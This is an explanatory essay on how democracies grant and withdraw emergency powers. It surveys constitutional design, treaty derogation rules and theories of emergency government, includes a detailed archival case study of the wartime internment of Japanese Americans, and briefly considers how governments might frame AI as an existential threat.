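# Emergency powers in democracies facing threats described as existential, and what they suggest about AI

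## What emergency powers are and how a threat comes to be treated as existential

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only in a crisis and that relax the ordinary limits on it. Most democracies keep them for wars, uprisings, epidemics and disasters, on the view that a legislature debating at its normal pace may act too slowly to save the state. The powers usually go to the executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the ministries and agencies below them. In wars and rebellions, people have long asked how much power moves to the executive when a democracy believes its survival is at stake, and whether it moves back. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), which some politicians and developers describe as a matter of national or even human survival.

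Nearly all constitutions have emergency clauses. France wrote the first modern one into its constitution in 1795, and Spain and the new Latin American republics copied the idea within decades. The International Law Association reports that 166 of the 180 constitutions in one large database had emergency provisions in 2021, and that 123 of them allowed the government to suspend constitutional rights. Governments use these clauses often. In *State of Emergency*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count at least 137 countries that declared an emergency at least once between 1985 and the 2010s (one chapter ends the count in 2014, another in 2019). At the beginning of May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional emergency. These totals include both democracies and dictatorships, so they measure how common emergency powers are but provide little evidence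 of how those powers affect democracies.

### The parts of a state of emergency

A state of emergency is a formal declaration that activates emergency powers. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the same book, the two economists break down the emergency provisions of 351 current and defunct constitutions into parts. Their scheme provides a convenient order for discussing those parts.

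A declaration of emergency needs a trigger, the kind of event that justifies it. Constitutions have come to name more triggers since the middle of the twentieth century, and a typical modern one names two of the six covered in the chapter. Disasters show the largest rise, from about 7 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions in 1950 to 38 percent in 2017. War is now the most common trigger, up from 32 percent to 49 percent over the same period. Internal security began at about the same share as war but rose only to 39 percent, and "general danger" went from 17 to 26 percent. Economic emergencies (8 percent in 2017) and threats to the constitutional order (4 percent) are still rare.

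None of the six mentions a technology, though "general danger" could cover almost anything. Some texts are even looser, such as Chad's constitution, which allows emergency powers when the country's ability to meet its international commitments is threatened.

Someone then has to decide whether the triggering event has happened. In 2017 the head of state held that right in 81 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions, up from 59 percent in 1950, largely because the states that gained independence in the 1950s and 1960s gave it to their presidents. About one in ten gave it to the whole cabinet. About 56 percent of emergency constitutions in 2017 required a second body to approve the declaration, most often the first or only chamber of the legislature, up from 44 percent in 1950. Without such a rule, one person can both judge the danger and take emergency powers.

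The powers available in an emergency vary widely. Many constitutions let the head of state rule by decree, making law without a vote of the legislature. Others allow soldiers to operate within the country, or let the government levy forced loans and collect taxes early. Armenia's 1995 constitution barred votes of no confidence during an emergency. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, also describes provisions that let a government delay elections.

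Emergency powers usually include the power to suspend rights, commonly freedom of movement, the right to assemble or strike, freedom of the press, and protection against searches without a warrant. Some constitutions strictly limit this power. Ecuador's president may suspend only the rights on a closed list, including privacy of the home and of correspondence, while in Peru the right to challenge a detention in court (habeas corpus) remains in force in every emergency, according to *Derogation in times of public emergency*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The constitutions of Argentina and India, by contrast, contain no explicit substantive limit on how far a suspension may go, according to the International Law Association.

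Constitutional text and practice differ most on how long an emergency lasts. The Roman Republic gave its emergency rulers six months at most. By 2017, about 36 percent of constitutions set a fixed period and required legislative approval for any extension, roughly double the share in 1979. Yet Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and Colombia was under one for nearly all of the period from 1945 to 1995.

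The last power is the power to end the emergency, and the obvious safeguard is to give it to someone other than the person who exercises the emergency powers. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each renewal require a larger majority in parliament than the one before, so that an ever smaller minority could stop it. Even a refusal to renew may change little in practice. When Nigeria's legislature let the emergency in three north-eastern states lapse in 2014, the US State Department found little or no effect on day-to-day operations there.

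*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* concludes that checks on emergency government have generally weakened while checks on ordinary government have grown. The chapter's figures look more mixed. Heads of state have gained the right to declare emergencies, and the grounds for doing so have widened, but approval rules and time limits have also spread. A written clause also sets only the most that a government may do, which can be more than it does in practice. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that a return to the earlier state of affairs takes longer where the executive had more power to gain from declaring an emergency. This fits the ratchet effect, in which powers gained in a crisis shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier level.

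### Constitutions, statutes and crisis laws

A constitutional emergency rests on a clause in the constitution. Many governments can also declare a statutory emergency, which rests on an ordinary act that the legislature passed in advance for later use. The United States relies mainly on statutes, through the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president control foreign transactions after declaring an emergency about a threat from abroad. The International Law Association lists the United States, Canada and Japan among the countries whose constitutions have no emergency exception or no power to suspend constitutional rights, although the US Constitution does allow the suspension of habeas corpus in a rebellion or invasion. Figures about constitutions therefore leave out most of what an American president can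 do. They also leave out a weakness of statutes. Bjørnskov and Voigt point out that a legislature can quickly rewrite a statute during the crisis it was supposed to govern.

A government may ask for new ordinary laws instead of formally declaring an emergency. West Germany did so in the 1970s, when it changed its code of criminal procedure in response to left-wing terrorism. Such a law can pass through every normal stage of debate and still shift power to the executive, and the International Law Association treats the incorporation of emergency powers into ordinary law as one kind of "de facto" emergency. A declared emergency can expire, but a crisis law stays in force until a majority repeals it, unless it includes a sunset clause. Such a clause ends the law on a set date if the legislature does not renew it.

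Emergency powers can also change ordinary law permanently. Türkiye declared an emergency after the attempted coup of July 2016 and issued 32 emergency decrees over the next two years. The government used them to dismiss 125,678 people from public service and make about 1,000 permanent amendments to national law.

### Derogation

Derogation is a lawful, declared and temporary suspension of some of the rights that a constitution or treaty protects. The main global rule on what a state may suspend is Article 4 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty on basic liberties in force since 1976.

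A state may invoke Article 4 only in a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation", and only after officially proclaiming the emergency. Its measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires, must respect its other duties under international law, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must tell the other parties at once, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and must notify them again when the suspension ends.

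Some rights lie beyond reach in any emergency:

- the right to life
- freedom from torture, from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and from medical experiments without consent
- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from prison for failing to fulfil a contract
- freedom from punishment for an act that was no crime when the person committed it
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

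The treaty's list of rights that a state may never suspend does not include free speech, assembly, privacy or liberty from arbitrary arrest, which are the rights that governments most often restrict in a crisis. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), an interpretation by the experts who monitor the treaty, adds some protections. Under this interpretation, a state may never take hostages, detain people secretly or abandon the basic elements of a fair trial, and a detainee must always be able to ask a court whether the detention is lawful. The Committee also distinguishes derogation, the suspension of rights in an emergency, from the limits that the treaty allows in normal times. A government may restrict movement to protect public health without derogating, for example, and the Committee considers such limits generally sufficient even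 in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident.

Under UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation*, a set of guidelines on the treaty, a threat to the life of the nation must be actual or imminent, affect the whole population, and endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. UNODC quotes another of the principles, which bars a state from acting merely from "apprehension of potential danger". It would be hard to show that a harm experts only forecast meets this standard, however large the harm. The principles do not, however, bind a government as the treaty does.

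Compliance with notification rules is patchy. According to figures cited by the International Law Association, 107 states declared a domestic emergency during the pandemic, but only 31 notified an international treaty body. Some states had reasons not to notify. Belgium, for example, judged that the European human rights treaty's ordinary limits on rights already covered its measures, and the African human rights charter has no derogation clause.

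### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

All these rules depend on a prior judgement that the nation's life is in danger. That judgement is usually political, and courts are reluctant to make it. The International Law Association observes that domestic judges tend to examine particular measures rather than whether an emergency exists.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a president or a general, claims that a state, a people or some other valued thing will not survive without urgent action. Unless the audience accepts the claim, this is only an attempt at securitization. Acceptance allows the speaker to take an exceptional measure that would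 have failed as ordinary policy.

In March 2022, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador asked the Legislative Assembly for a state of emergency, arguing that criminal gangs threatened the life, peace and security of the population. The Assembly agreed. The government suspended constitutional rights and imprisoned more than 77,000 suspected gang members, many of them on unverified tip-offs. Voters also backed Bukele, re-electing him in February 2024 although the constitution prohibited re-election. The International Law Association considers the popularity of his campaign against the gangs a major factor in his re-election.

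Securitization theory is least precise about who counts as the audience and what counts as acceptance. Emergency law sometimes settles this by naming a body that must vote. Elsewhere, acceptance may mean only that nobody with the power to object did so, which makes securitization easy to identify after the fact but hard to predict.

A securitized threat can still be real. Ukraine declared martial law in February 2022 because Russia had invaded, and few claims about a nation's survival have been better founded. Securitization theory concerns what such a claim allows the speaker to do, and judging the size of the danger requires other kinds of inquiry. Even when the threat is real, the measures taken against it can be excessive. After the attacks of September 2001, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the country faced an emergency but held that detaining foreign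 suspects without trial was a disproportionate response.

People now make two claims of this kind about AI. One, called race framing, is that losing an AI competition to a rival state would threaten the nation's survival or security. In American politics, the rival is nearly always China.

Catastrophe framing is the claim that advanced AI itself could kill or disempower humanity or cause mass harm, whichever country builds it.

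Officials in 2025 and 2026 have described the threat from AI both as losing a race to develop it and as the technology itself. A government that fears losing the race has reason to speed up its developers by steering money, electricity and chips towards them and removing rules that slow them down. If it fears the technology, it has reason to license developers, inspect them or order them to stop. Either course could give the executive powers it does not have in ordinary times.

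Theories of emergency government explain why power might shift during an emergency and why it might not shift back, but they cannot establish how often this happens. Archives and court files can reveal what officials knew when they claimed a danger, but only one case at a time and often decades later. Oversight reports can test whether a power achieved anything, because they come from people with access to secret files. Counting declarations shows how long emergencies last, but it treats a forgotten sanctions order the same as a war. The history of nuclear weapons is a single case, useful because the danger never went away. Statistics across countries allow comparison, but they make it hard to separate the effects of a declaration from those of the crisis behind it. Surveys and experiments can isolate a threat's effect on public opinion, but respondents' choices usually have no consequences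 for them. Court rulings, legislative votes and expiry dates record which powers were given back. The record on AI itself covers only a few years, so any forecast has to rely on the older cases and on how closely AI resembles them.

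## Theories of why democracies give their executives emergency powers

The Roman Republic divided its highest office between two consuls, each of whom could block the other. This kept would-be kings in check but made it hard to fight off an invasion, so in a grave emergency the Romans let one man, called a dictator, command alone. A consul appointed him, usually at the Senate's request. He could serve for at most six months, and custom obliged him to resign sooner if he finished his task.

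Modern theorists of emergency power largely disagree about whether a democracy can repeat the Roman arrangement of handing over power in a crisis and getting it back afterwards. Some think good rules make this possible. Others think no rule can bind a ruler who decides what counts as a crisis, or that the ruler always keeps some of the power.

### Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), thought that modern democracies had already repeated it. He studied crisis government in the United States, Britain, France and the German republic of 1919 to 1933. He used "constitutional dictatorship" to mean all the emergency powers that constitutional states use to save themselves.

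His argument starts from the usual case for emergency powers, that a government built on debate and compromise may be too slow for a war, a rebellion or an economic collapse. The government must therefore change as much as the crisis requires, which in practice gives it more power and the people fewer rights. Its only duty while it holds the extra power is to "end the crisis and restore normal times".

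Rossiter's first example was the United States in the Second World War. Congress gave the executive power to control prices, the military ruled Hawaii, and the government forced tens of thousands of citizens from their homes on the Pacific coast. When the war ended, the country was still a democracy. Remaining a democracy is a lenient test, because the government can still keep much of the power it gained. Rossiter himself wrote that every constitutional government that used emergency powers came out permanently changed, always with a stronger state. He thought some of these changes might be good, such as the federal powers over farming that Congress accepted in the crisis of 1933, but he wanted legislatures to make such choices in calmer times.

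He proposed eleven conditions citizens could use to judge an emergency regime. The regime must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution, someone other than the future dictator must decide to begin it, and the government must provide at the outset for ending it. While it lasts, officials must act within the law, curb rights and procedures no more than the crisis demands, adopt only provisional measures, and share power with every group that wants to defend the constitution. They must remain answerable for everything they do. Someone other than the dictator must decide when to stop, the regime may not outlast the crisis, and the country must then return as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

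American practice breaks the rule against self-appointment. As Rossiter complained, most of the president's emergency powers took effect when the president alone declared an emergency. Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered the greatest of constitutional dictators, appointed himself. Rossiter expected little help from the courts and relied on legislatures and public opinion to enforce the conditions. In a preface to the 1963 edition, he conceded that the book gave too much weight to the law and too little to the sociology and psychology of crises.

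The conditions also assume that a crisis will end. The law professor William Quirk, introducing a new edition of Rossiter's book two months after the attacks of September 2001, pointed out that a government cannot meet most of the conditions in a war on terrorism with no foreseeable end. Rossiter had partly anticipated this, writing that emergency powers might well become the rule in the atomic age.

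### Schmitt, Agamben and the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, doubted that any set of conditions could bind a ruler in a real emergency. His *Dictatorship* (1921) distinguishes two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator, commissioned by an existing authority, suspends the constitution to save it, as in Rome. A sovereign dictator abolishes the old order to found a new one and claims to act for the people, as the revolutionary National Convention did in France in the 1790s.

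A year later, in *Political Theology*, Schmitt defined the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". He reasoned that legal rules presuppose a normal situation. Nobody can list in advance every possible danger or every measure that might be needed to overcome it, so somebody has to decide whether the situation is still normal, and no rule can determine the answer. In his view, whoever makes that decision holds the highest power in the state, even if the constitution places that power elsewhere. *Securing Democracy?* (Khakee 2009), a comparison of emergency rules in Europe, summarizes Schmitt's political conclusion as the claim that liberalism will always have to yield to authoritarian rule in an emergency.

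Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution became the standard test case for these ideas. Its Article 48 let the president take "the measures necessary" to restore public safety and order, with armed force if need be, and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression, assembly and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, at once. The Reichstag could demand that he revoke the measures, but he could dissolve the Reichstag.

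Presidents invoked Article 48 about 250 times in thirteen years. In the early 1920s its use resembled the Roman dictatorship. President Friedrich Ebert invoked it against uprisings and during the hyperinflation of 1923, and ordinary government then resumed. In July 1930 the Reichstag demanded that the government withdraw an emergency budget decree. President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and reissued a revised version of the decree, and from then on chancellors governed increasingly by decree. After the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hitler's cabinet obtained a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven rights and stayed in force until 1945. In Schmitt's terms, the article was written for a commissarial dictator but helped a sovereign dictator take power.

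Rossiter blamed the loose wording of Article 48, which made dictatorship "simply too easy a matter". Quirk adds that the drafters made a fatal mistake when they chose the Reichstag as guardian but let the president dismiss it. A follower of Schmitt could answer that better drafting would have changed little, and this has some merit. In July 1932 German voters gave more than half the seats to the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to end the republic. No clause can make a parliament defend a constitution that most of its members reject. Weimar therefore cannot show whether legal limits hold when the main parties want to keep their democracy.

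Later constitution-makers drew opposite conclusions about how far the law should regulate emergency powers. Khakee finds detailed emergency rules in countries with recent experience of authoritarian government, such as Germany, Spain, Portugal and Greece. Switzerland, Norway and arguably France, by contrast, treat emergency powers as largely outside the law.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben accepts much of Schmitt's analysis but rejects his politics. In *State of Exception* he claims that the state of emergency has become "the dominant paradigm of government in contemporary politics". In his account, governments since the First World War have come to rely routinely on decrees and delegated lawmaking, often without declaring an emergency. He points to the American military order of November 2001 on foreign terrorism suspects, under which detainees were neither prisoners of war nor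 charged with a crime. If Agamben is right, executives do not give up emergency powers after a crisis, because governing with those powers has replaced normal government.

The claim is so broad that it is hard to test. If an ordinary statute, debated in parliament and open to challenge in court, can count as a form of exception, almost nothing could count against it. The legal scholar Oren Gross (2020), in *Emergency's Challenges*, describes more specific ways in which an emergency can become normal, each of which a researcher can look for in the statute book. A government may use restrictive powers without acknowledging an emergency. Emergency rules may pile up until the legal system depends on them and they are hard to remove. Courts and parliaments may read a right so narrowly that it shrinks without anyone suspending it. Legislatures may keep renewing temporary laws, and Gross regards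 sunset clauses as "mere bumps" on the way.

### Security against liberty

The American legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, defend a strong emergency executive from inside liberal democracy. Their question is how far judges should defer to it. They developed the answer in a book, *Terror in the Balance* (2007), and the argument runs as follows:

1. A government wants both security and liberty. It can sometimes improve both, for instance by dropping a policy that restricts people and protects nobody. Once it has used up such chances it stands on a frontier, where more of one costs some of the other.
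2. A serious threat makes security measures more valuable. A search or detention that would be intolerable in normal times may then be worth its cost in liberty.
3. The executive knows more about the threat than judges do, and it can act faster.
4. A judge who overrules the executive is therefore more likely to worsen the balance than to improve it, and the delay may itself be dangerous.
5. Courts should therefore defer more in an emergency than in normal times, for example by upholding any measure that has a rational basis.

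Posner and Vermeule accept that an executive may misuse such deference for political gain, but think the added security justifies the risk. To refute them, a critic has to show that emergencies make executive decisions systematically worse, or that the damage lasts. Showing that governments make mistakes in emergencies is not enough, because governments and courts also make mistakes in normal times.

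Those who think emergencies make decisions worse usually blame fear. Gross draws on psychological research to explain how. People judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, so the images of the burning Twin Towers raised the apparent risk of another attack. People also tend to ignore the probability of an outcome if it is terrible enough. Gross quotes Vice President Dick Cheney, who held that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda obtain a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The loss of liberty seems distant and abstract by comparison. Judges and legislators also tend to trust the security experts who hold the secret information, and some interest groups gain when a threat seems large.

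Acting on a small probability can be rational if the possible loss is enormous. Cheney's rule goes wrong because it ignores the probability, which makes any measure look justified. This matters most for threats that people call existential, where the loss is as large as possible and the probability is usually disputed.

Posner and Vermeule (2004) answered the panic argument by suggesting that mainstream support for measures that increase security but moderately reduce liberty may come from "a simple recalculation of costs". Legislatures do not always panic either. Vermeule later studied three laws that American and British legislators passed within a year of a major terrorist attack. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a blog post about his essay, describes the worry behind it, which is that frightened lawmakers give the executive unlimited authority. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, one of the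 three laws, does not fit that worry well. Tony Blair's government asked for power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, but the House of Commons allowed 28.

The tradeoff argument is weaker when the people who lose liberty are not the people who gain security. The legal scholar David Cole argued in *Enemy Aliens* (2003) that American governments have repeatedly sacrificed the liberty of foreigners, who cannot vote, for the safety of citizens. A majority that gives up none of its own liberty has little reason to ask whether the added security justifies the loss, so the political process may settle far from the best balance. American constitutional lawyers have long argued that courts should step in when politics fails a minority in this way. Posner and Vermeule answer in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* (2006) that such failures are no more likely in an emergency than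 in normal times, and that courts are even less able to correct them in an emergency. That would justify deference only if the failures were also no more harmful in an emergency, and an unfair rule about detention does far more harm than an unfair rule about licences.

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, attacked the idea of the frontier in *In Case of Emergency* (2009). He observed that hospital emergency staff follow strict protocols, such as checking a patient's blood type before a transfusion, because people in a hurry make dangerous mistakes. If governments resemble hospitals in this way, an executive that decides quickly and in secret will often fall short of the frontier by detaining the wrong people or chasing false leads. An outside check could then improve both security and liberty. A defender of deference can reply that medical protocols rest on thousands of similar cases, while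 a new kind of attack has no precedents. The disagreement is a factual one about how good executive decisions were in past emergencies.

### Breaking the law openly

Gross doubts that ordinary law can contain an emergency, and he also distrusts the habit of stretching the law to fit one. In a 2003 article he proposed that officials who believe they must break the law to save the country should break it, admit it publicly, and accept the public's judgement. The public may then ratify the act, for example through a pardon, a law that protects the officials from liability, or re-election, or it may refuse and let them face trial or dismissal.

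Thomas Jefferson acted in roughly this way in 1803. He did not believe the Constitution allowed him to buy the Louisiana Territory from France, but he bought it and argued that officials in such a position must "throw themselves on their country" for approval. Gross sees an advantage in leaving the law unchanged. If a court bends a rule to permit an emergency measure, the next government inherits a precedent, which an admitted breach does not create. The risk of prison also gives officials a reason to hesitate.

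Gross's own account of fear weakens his proposal. A public that rallies behind its leaders and overestimates the danger may ratify almost anything, so an official who expects approval risks little. The proposal also fails if the official keeps the act secret. The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus objects that Gross gives up on law too early, since legislatures and courts can design forms of review that suit emergencies. He equally criticizes very deferential courts, which he thinks make an unchecked executive appear lawful.

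### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the ratchet effect its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divided a crisis into five stages: normal government, rapid expansion, a peak, retrenchment, and a new normal in which government remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. In his account, government power does recede after the peak, but only partly, whereas Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet that popularizes his work, describes it as advancing "inexorably".

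The top rate of American federal income tax went through such a sequence during and after the First World War. It was 7 percent in 1915, rose to 67 percent in 1917, the year the United States entered the war, and peaked at 77 percent in 1918. Congress cut it in stages during the early 1920s, to 25 percent in 1925. The cuts reversed about three quarters of the increase but left the rate at more than three times its 1915 level.

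Higgs attributed the shortfall mainly to a change in beliefs. Citizens who have lived under wartime controls come to see them as legitimate. New agencies also lobby to keep the controls, as do the groups that benefit, and court rulings that upheld the measures remain precedents.

Posner and Vermeule find the ratchet theory unconvincing. They see no mechanism that would let executive power rise but not fall, and they think the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to emergency measures. Executive power has grown, but they think long-term changes in technology and population are a more plausible cause than a series of emergencies. Individual rights may have grown over time too, which a ratchet towards state power would not explain. They also question whether lasting change is bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, their reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet,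 they argue that upheaval can free a country from political stagnation.

The objection about long-term trends applies to the income tax example. Congress introduced the tax only in 1913 and had already raised the top rate to 15 percent in 1916, so the rate might have reached 25 percent without a war, though probably more slowly. The objection about mechanism is weaker, because Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, identifies a mechanism in constitutional design. Constitutions devote far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they must end. If a president can declare an emergency alone and only a new vote of the legislature can stop it, executive power will grow more easily than it shrinks, even if nobody panics.

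### What each theory would lead one to expect

A return of emergency powers to their earlier level would best fit Posner and Vermeule's theory. If governments weigh liberty against security sensibly, these powers should shrink as the threat shrinks. Judges may help. In *Holmes on Emergencies*, an essay on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, Vermeule describes a cycle in which courts defer at first and reassert themselves later. A full return would also meet Rossiter's last condition, although he did not expect any country to meet it perfectly.

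Higgs predicts that government power will only partly return to its earlier level after a crisis, and Rossiter reported this pattern. It counts as a ratchet only if the remaining power exceeds what the earlier trend would have produced and the danger has passed. A government that keeps a power because the threat persists is doing what Posner and Vermeule recommend, so a fair test needs a measure of the threat that does not come from the officials who want to keep the power.

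If emergency powers do not shrink, or if they become part of ordinary law and keep growing, Agamben's theory explains this better. Under Schmitt's sovereign dictator, the old constitution itself would disappear instead. If Gross is right, emergency measures that courts or legislatures made lawful should last longer than those that officials openly admitted were illegal.

Whether an emergency power appears to have been fully rolled back also depends on the starting date. Britain's limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge was 7 days under a 2000 law. Parliament raised it to 14 days in 2003 and to 28 in 2006, and a new government let it fall back to 14 in 2011. The limit was then the same as in 2005 but twice what it had been in 2000.

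## Archives and court files: the internment of Japanese Americans

Posner and Vermeule's case for judicial deference depends on the executive knowing more about the danger than judges do. Testing it requires records of what officials knew and what they told the judges, and almost all of these records are now public for the internment of Japanese Americans. During the Second World War, the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Historians can now read the intelligence reports officials wrote before the decision and the memoranda in which government lawyers argued about what to tell the Supreme Court.

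This is still only one case, and Congress ordered an inquiry into it because many people already suspected a serious wrong. Congress seldom investigates threats that officials judged correctly. But the case can show how a false claim of necessity got past the people who might have stopped it, and how long the correction took.

### From Pearl Harbor to the camps

When Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, people on the West Coast had been agitating against Japanese immigrants for more than forty years. Federal law barred the immigrants from becoming citizens, and western states forbade them to own land. Their American-born children were citizens, but most were just reaching voting age in 1940. People of Japanese descent never made up more than 3 percent of California's population, so politicians risked little by attacking them.

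Within weeks of attacking Pearl Harbor, Japan had taken Guam, Wake Island and Hong Kong, and people on the West Coast feared they were next. In mid-December newspapers quoted Navy Secretary Frank Knox as saying that a "fifth column", residents who secretly help an invader, had done very effective work in Hawaii. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress set up in 1980, found that the government soon knew the claim was untrue but did nothing effective to correct it.

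Much of what securitization theory calls the audience wanted harsh measures before the speaker, the federal government, proposed them. Newspapers, interest groups, California's governor, its attorney general Earl Warren and the West Coast's members of Congress first demanded controls on aliens, then the removal of citizens as well.

They found allies in the Army. In early February 1942 its chief of military police, Allen Gullion, proposed interning Japanese aliens inland and excluding citizens of Japanese descent from restricted zones. According to the National Park Service's *Historic Resource Study/Special History Study*, Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast, showed some enthusiasm but wanted to study the plan before endorsing it. A week later, on 14 February, he recommended excluding everyone of Japanese descent from the coast. He argued that ancestry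 determined loyalty, and he took the absence of sabotage so far as a sign that a coordinated attack was coming, so neither sabotage nor its absence could count against his case.

Several officials disagreed. Attorney General Francis Biddle thought removal was unnecessary. The FBI and naval intelligence officers thought it was enough to watch suspicious individuals or review their loyalty case by case, and the Army's General Staff did not believe Japan could mount a sustained attack on the coast. But Biddle never told President Franklin Roosevelt that removal would be unconstitutional without a proven military need, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson did not insist that DeWitt prove one. Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February without a Cabinet discussion. The order named no ethnic group but allowed the secretary of war and his commanders to exclude anyone from areas they chose.

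The order set no penalty for people who disobeyed, so the War Department asked Congress for a criminal law. DeWitt wanted the offence to be a felony because, as the Commission quotes him, "You can shoot a man to prevent the commission of a felony." Congress made it a misdemeanour after about an hour of discussion in the Senate and half an hour in the House, and Roosevelt signed the law on 21 March. In this case, legislative approval did little to restrain the executive.

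Neither the order nor the law required camps. DeWitt first told people to leave the coast and settle wherever they liked, which made little military sense, since there were also dams, bridges and war factories to sabotage inland. Milton Eisenhower, who ran the new civilian War Relocation Authority, wanted to place the removed families in ordinary jobs in the interior. In April the governors of the mountain states told him they would accept the families only under guard. He gave up his plan, at least for the time being, and confined them. The Commission notes that nobody offered a military reason for the confinement.

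The War Department's *Final Report* (1943), issued under DeWitt's name, presents it as an achievement that the Army moved 110,442 people in fewer than ninety operating days. None of them had an individual hearing first. Families sold homes and businesses in a hurry, took what they could carry, and lived behind barbed wire, one family to a barrack room.

### What officials knew

The White House had received an assessment a month before Pearl Harbor. Curtis Munson wrote it for John Franklin Carter, a journalist who gathered intelligence for Roosevelt. Munson had spent about a week in each of the coast's three naval districts, talking to intelligence officers, business people, students and priests. He concluded that most Japanese Americans were loyal and that there would be no uprising. But he expected some sabotage, mainly by agents sent from Japan, and he warned that local people could report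 the movements of ships and troops. Each naval district had 250 to 300 suspects under watch, but intelligence officers privately thought only 50 or 60 of them were really dangerous.

Three weeks of conversations is weak evidence. The summary on top of the report was also more alarming than the report itself. In *Memorandum on C.B. Munson's Report 'Japanese on the West Coast'*, Carter (1941) picked out five passages for his reader, the first about Japanese who would turn themselves into human bombs. After Pearl Harbor, in *Report and Suggestions Regarding Handling Japanese Question on the Coast*, Munson (1941) stood by his conclusions and disputed Knox's claims of a fifth column. He also proposed that officials throw his report away if Robert Shivers, the FBI's man in Honolulu, had changed his mind about the local Japanese since the attack.

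Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence had studied Japanese in Tokyo for three years and had worked on intelligence in Los Angeles since 1940. In his late January 1942 report, *Japanese Question, Report on*, he estimated that under 3 percent of Japanese Americans and resident Japanese aliens, or about 3,500 people nationwide, might act as saboteurs or agents. He wrote that the most dangerous were already in custody or belonged to groups whose members the authorities largely knew. He wanted boards of military, naval and Justice Department officials to review individual cases, and he warned that mass internment would itself probably cause sabotage and riots.

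Ringle's approach would still have restricted ordinary liberties, since his boards could have detained citizens they considered dangerous. But other naval officers who shared his approach thought only about 10,000 people needed to be removed, and the officers could have identified them by name. That would have spared roughly nine in ten of the people the Army removed.

DeWitt's *Final Report*, which his staff wrote in early 1943, relied heavily on stories of illegal radio transmitters and signal lights guiding enemy submarines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which monitored the airwaves around the clock, had checked the radio stories at the time. In a letter to Biddle, the FCC (1944) accounted for all 760 reports that had needed a field investigation on the coast before July 1942:

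| What investigators found | Reports |
|---|---|
| No radio signal at all | 641 |
| Licensed commercial stations | 65 |
| US Army and Navy stations | 29 |
| Local police stations | 12 |
| Stations in Japanese territory | 10 |
| Home record players | 3 |

DeWitt had also claimed that suspicious signals virtually stopped after the Army removed the Japanese. The FCC replied that reports of illegal radio signals, all of them unfounded, had risen and fallen on the coast much as they had elsewhere in the country. The FBI's director said he had no evidence of espionage on the West Coast after Pearl Harbor, according to the catalogue entry for Hoover (1944), in *Coram Nobis Exhibit W*.

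It is harder to say whether DeWitt lied. In *Memo from James Fly to Francis Biddle* (1944), Fly, the FCC's chairman, thought the general's command had honestly believed the stories at first, because its own radio crews were incompetent and had reported stations in Tokyo as spies in California. But an FCC official explained the work of locating transmitters to DeWitt and his staff in January 1942, and the agency kept them informed from then on. The Justice Department lawyer John Burling, in *Korematsu v. U.S.*, a memorandum to a superior, therefore called the claims "intentional falsehoods". The evidence fits an honest mistake better in early 1942 than in 1943, when DeWitt signed the report.

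The Commission found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by any Japanese American or resident Japanese alien on the West Coast. Some defenders of the removal cite Japanese diplomatic cables from 1941, read by American codebreakers, that mention efforts to recruit informants among Japanese Americans. The cables suggest that Japan had some agents on the coast, as Munson and Ringle had already assumed, but this does not mean that nobody could tell the agents from their neighbours.

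### Hawaii

By DeWitt's reasoning, Hawaii should have been the main concern. Japan had just bombed it, and nearly 158,000 people of Japanese descent lived there, more than 35 percent of the population. Yet the authorities took fewer than 2,000 of them into custody during the war, about 1 percent.

One explanation is that Hawaii could not function without its residents of Japanese ancestry, who made up a large part of the workforce. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser adds that moving them even to another island would have taken building materials, guards and ships that the war effort needed elsewhere. The Commission also cites political differences from the West Coast. Hawaii was more ethnically mixed and more tolerant, it had no well-organized anti-Japanese lobby, and its xenophobes had no effective voice in Congress because it was not yet a state.

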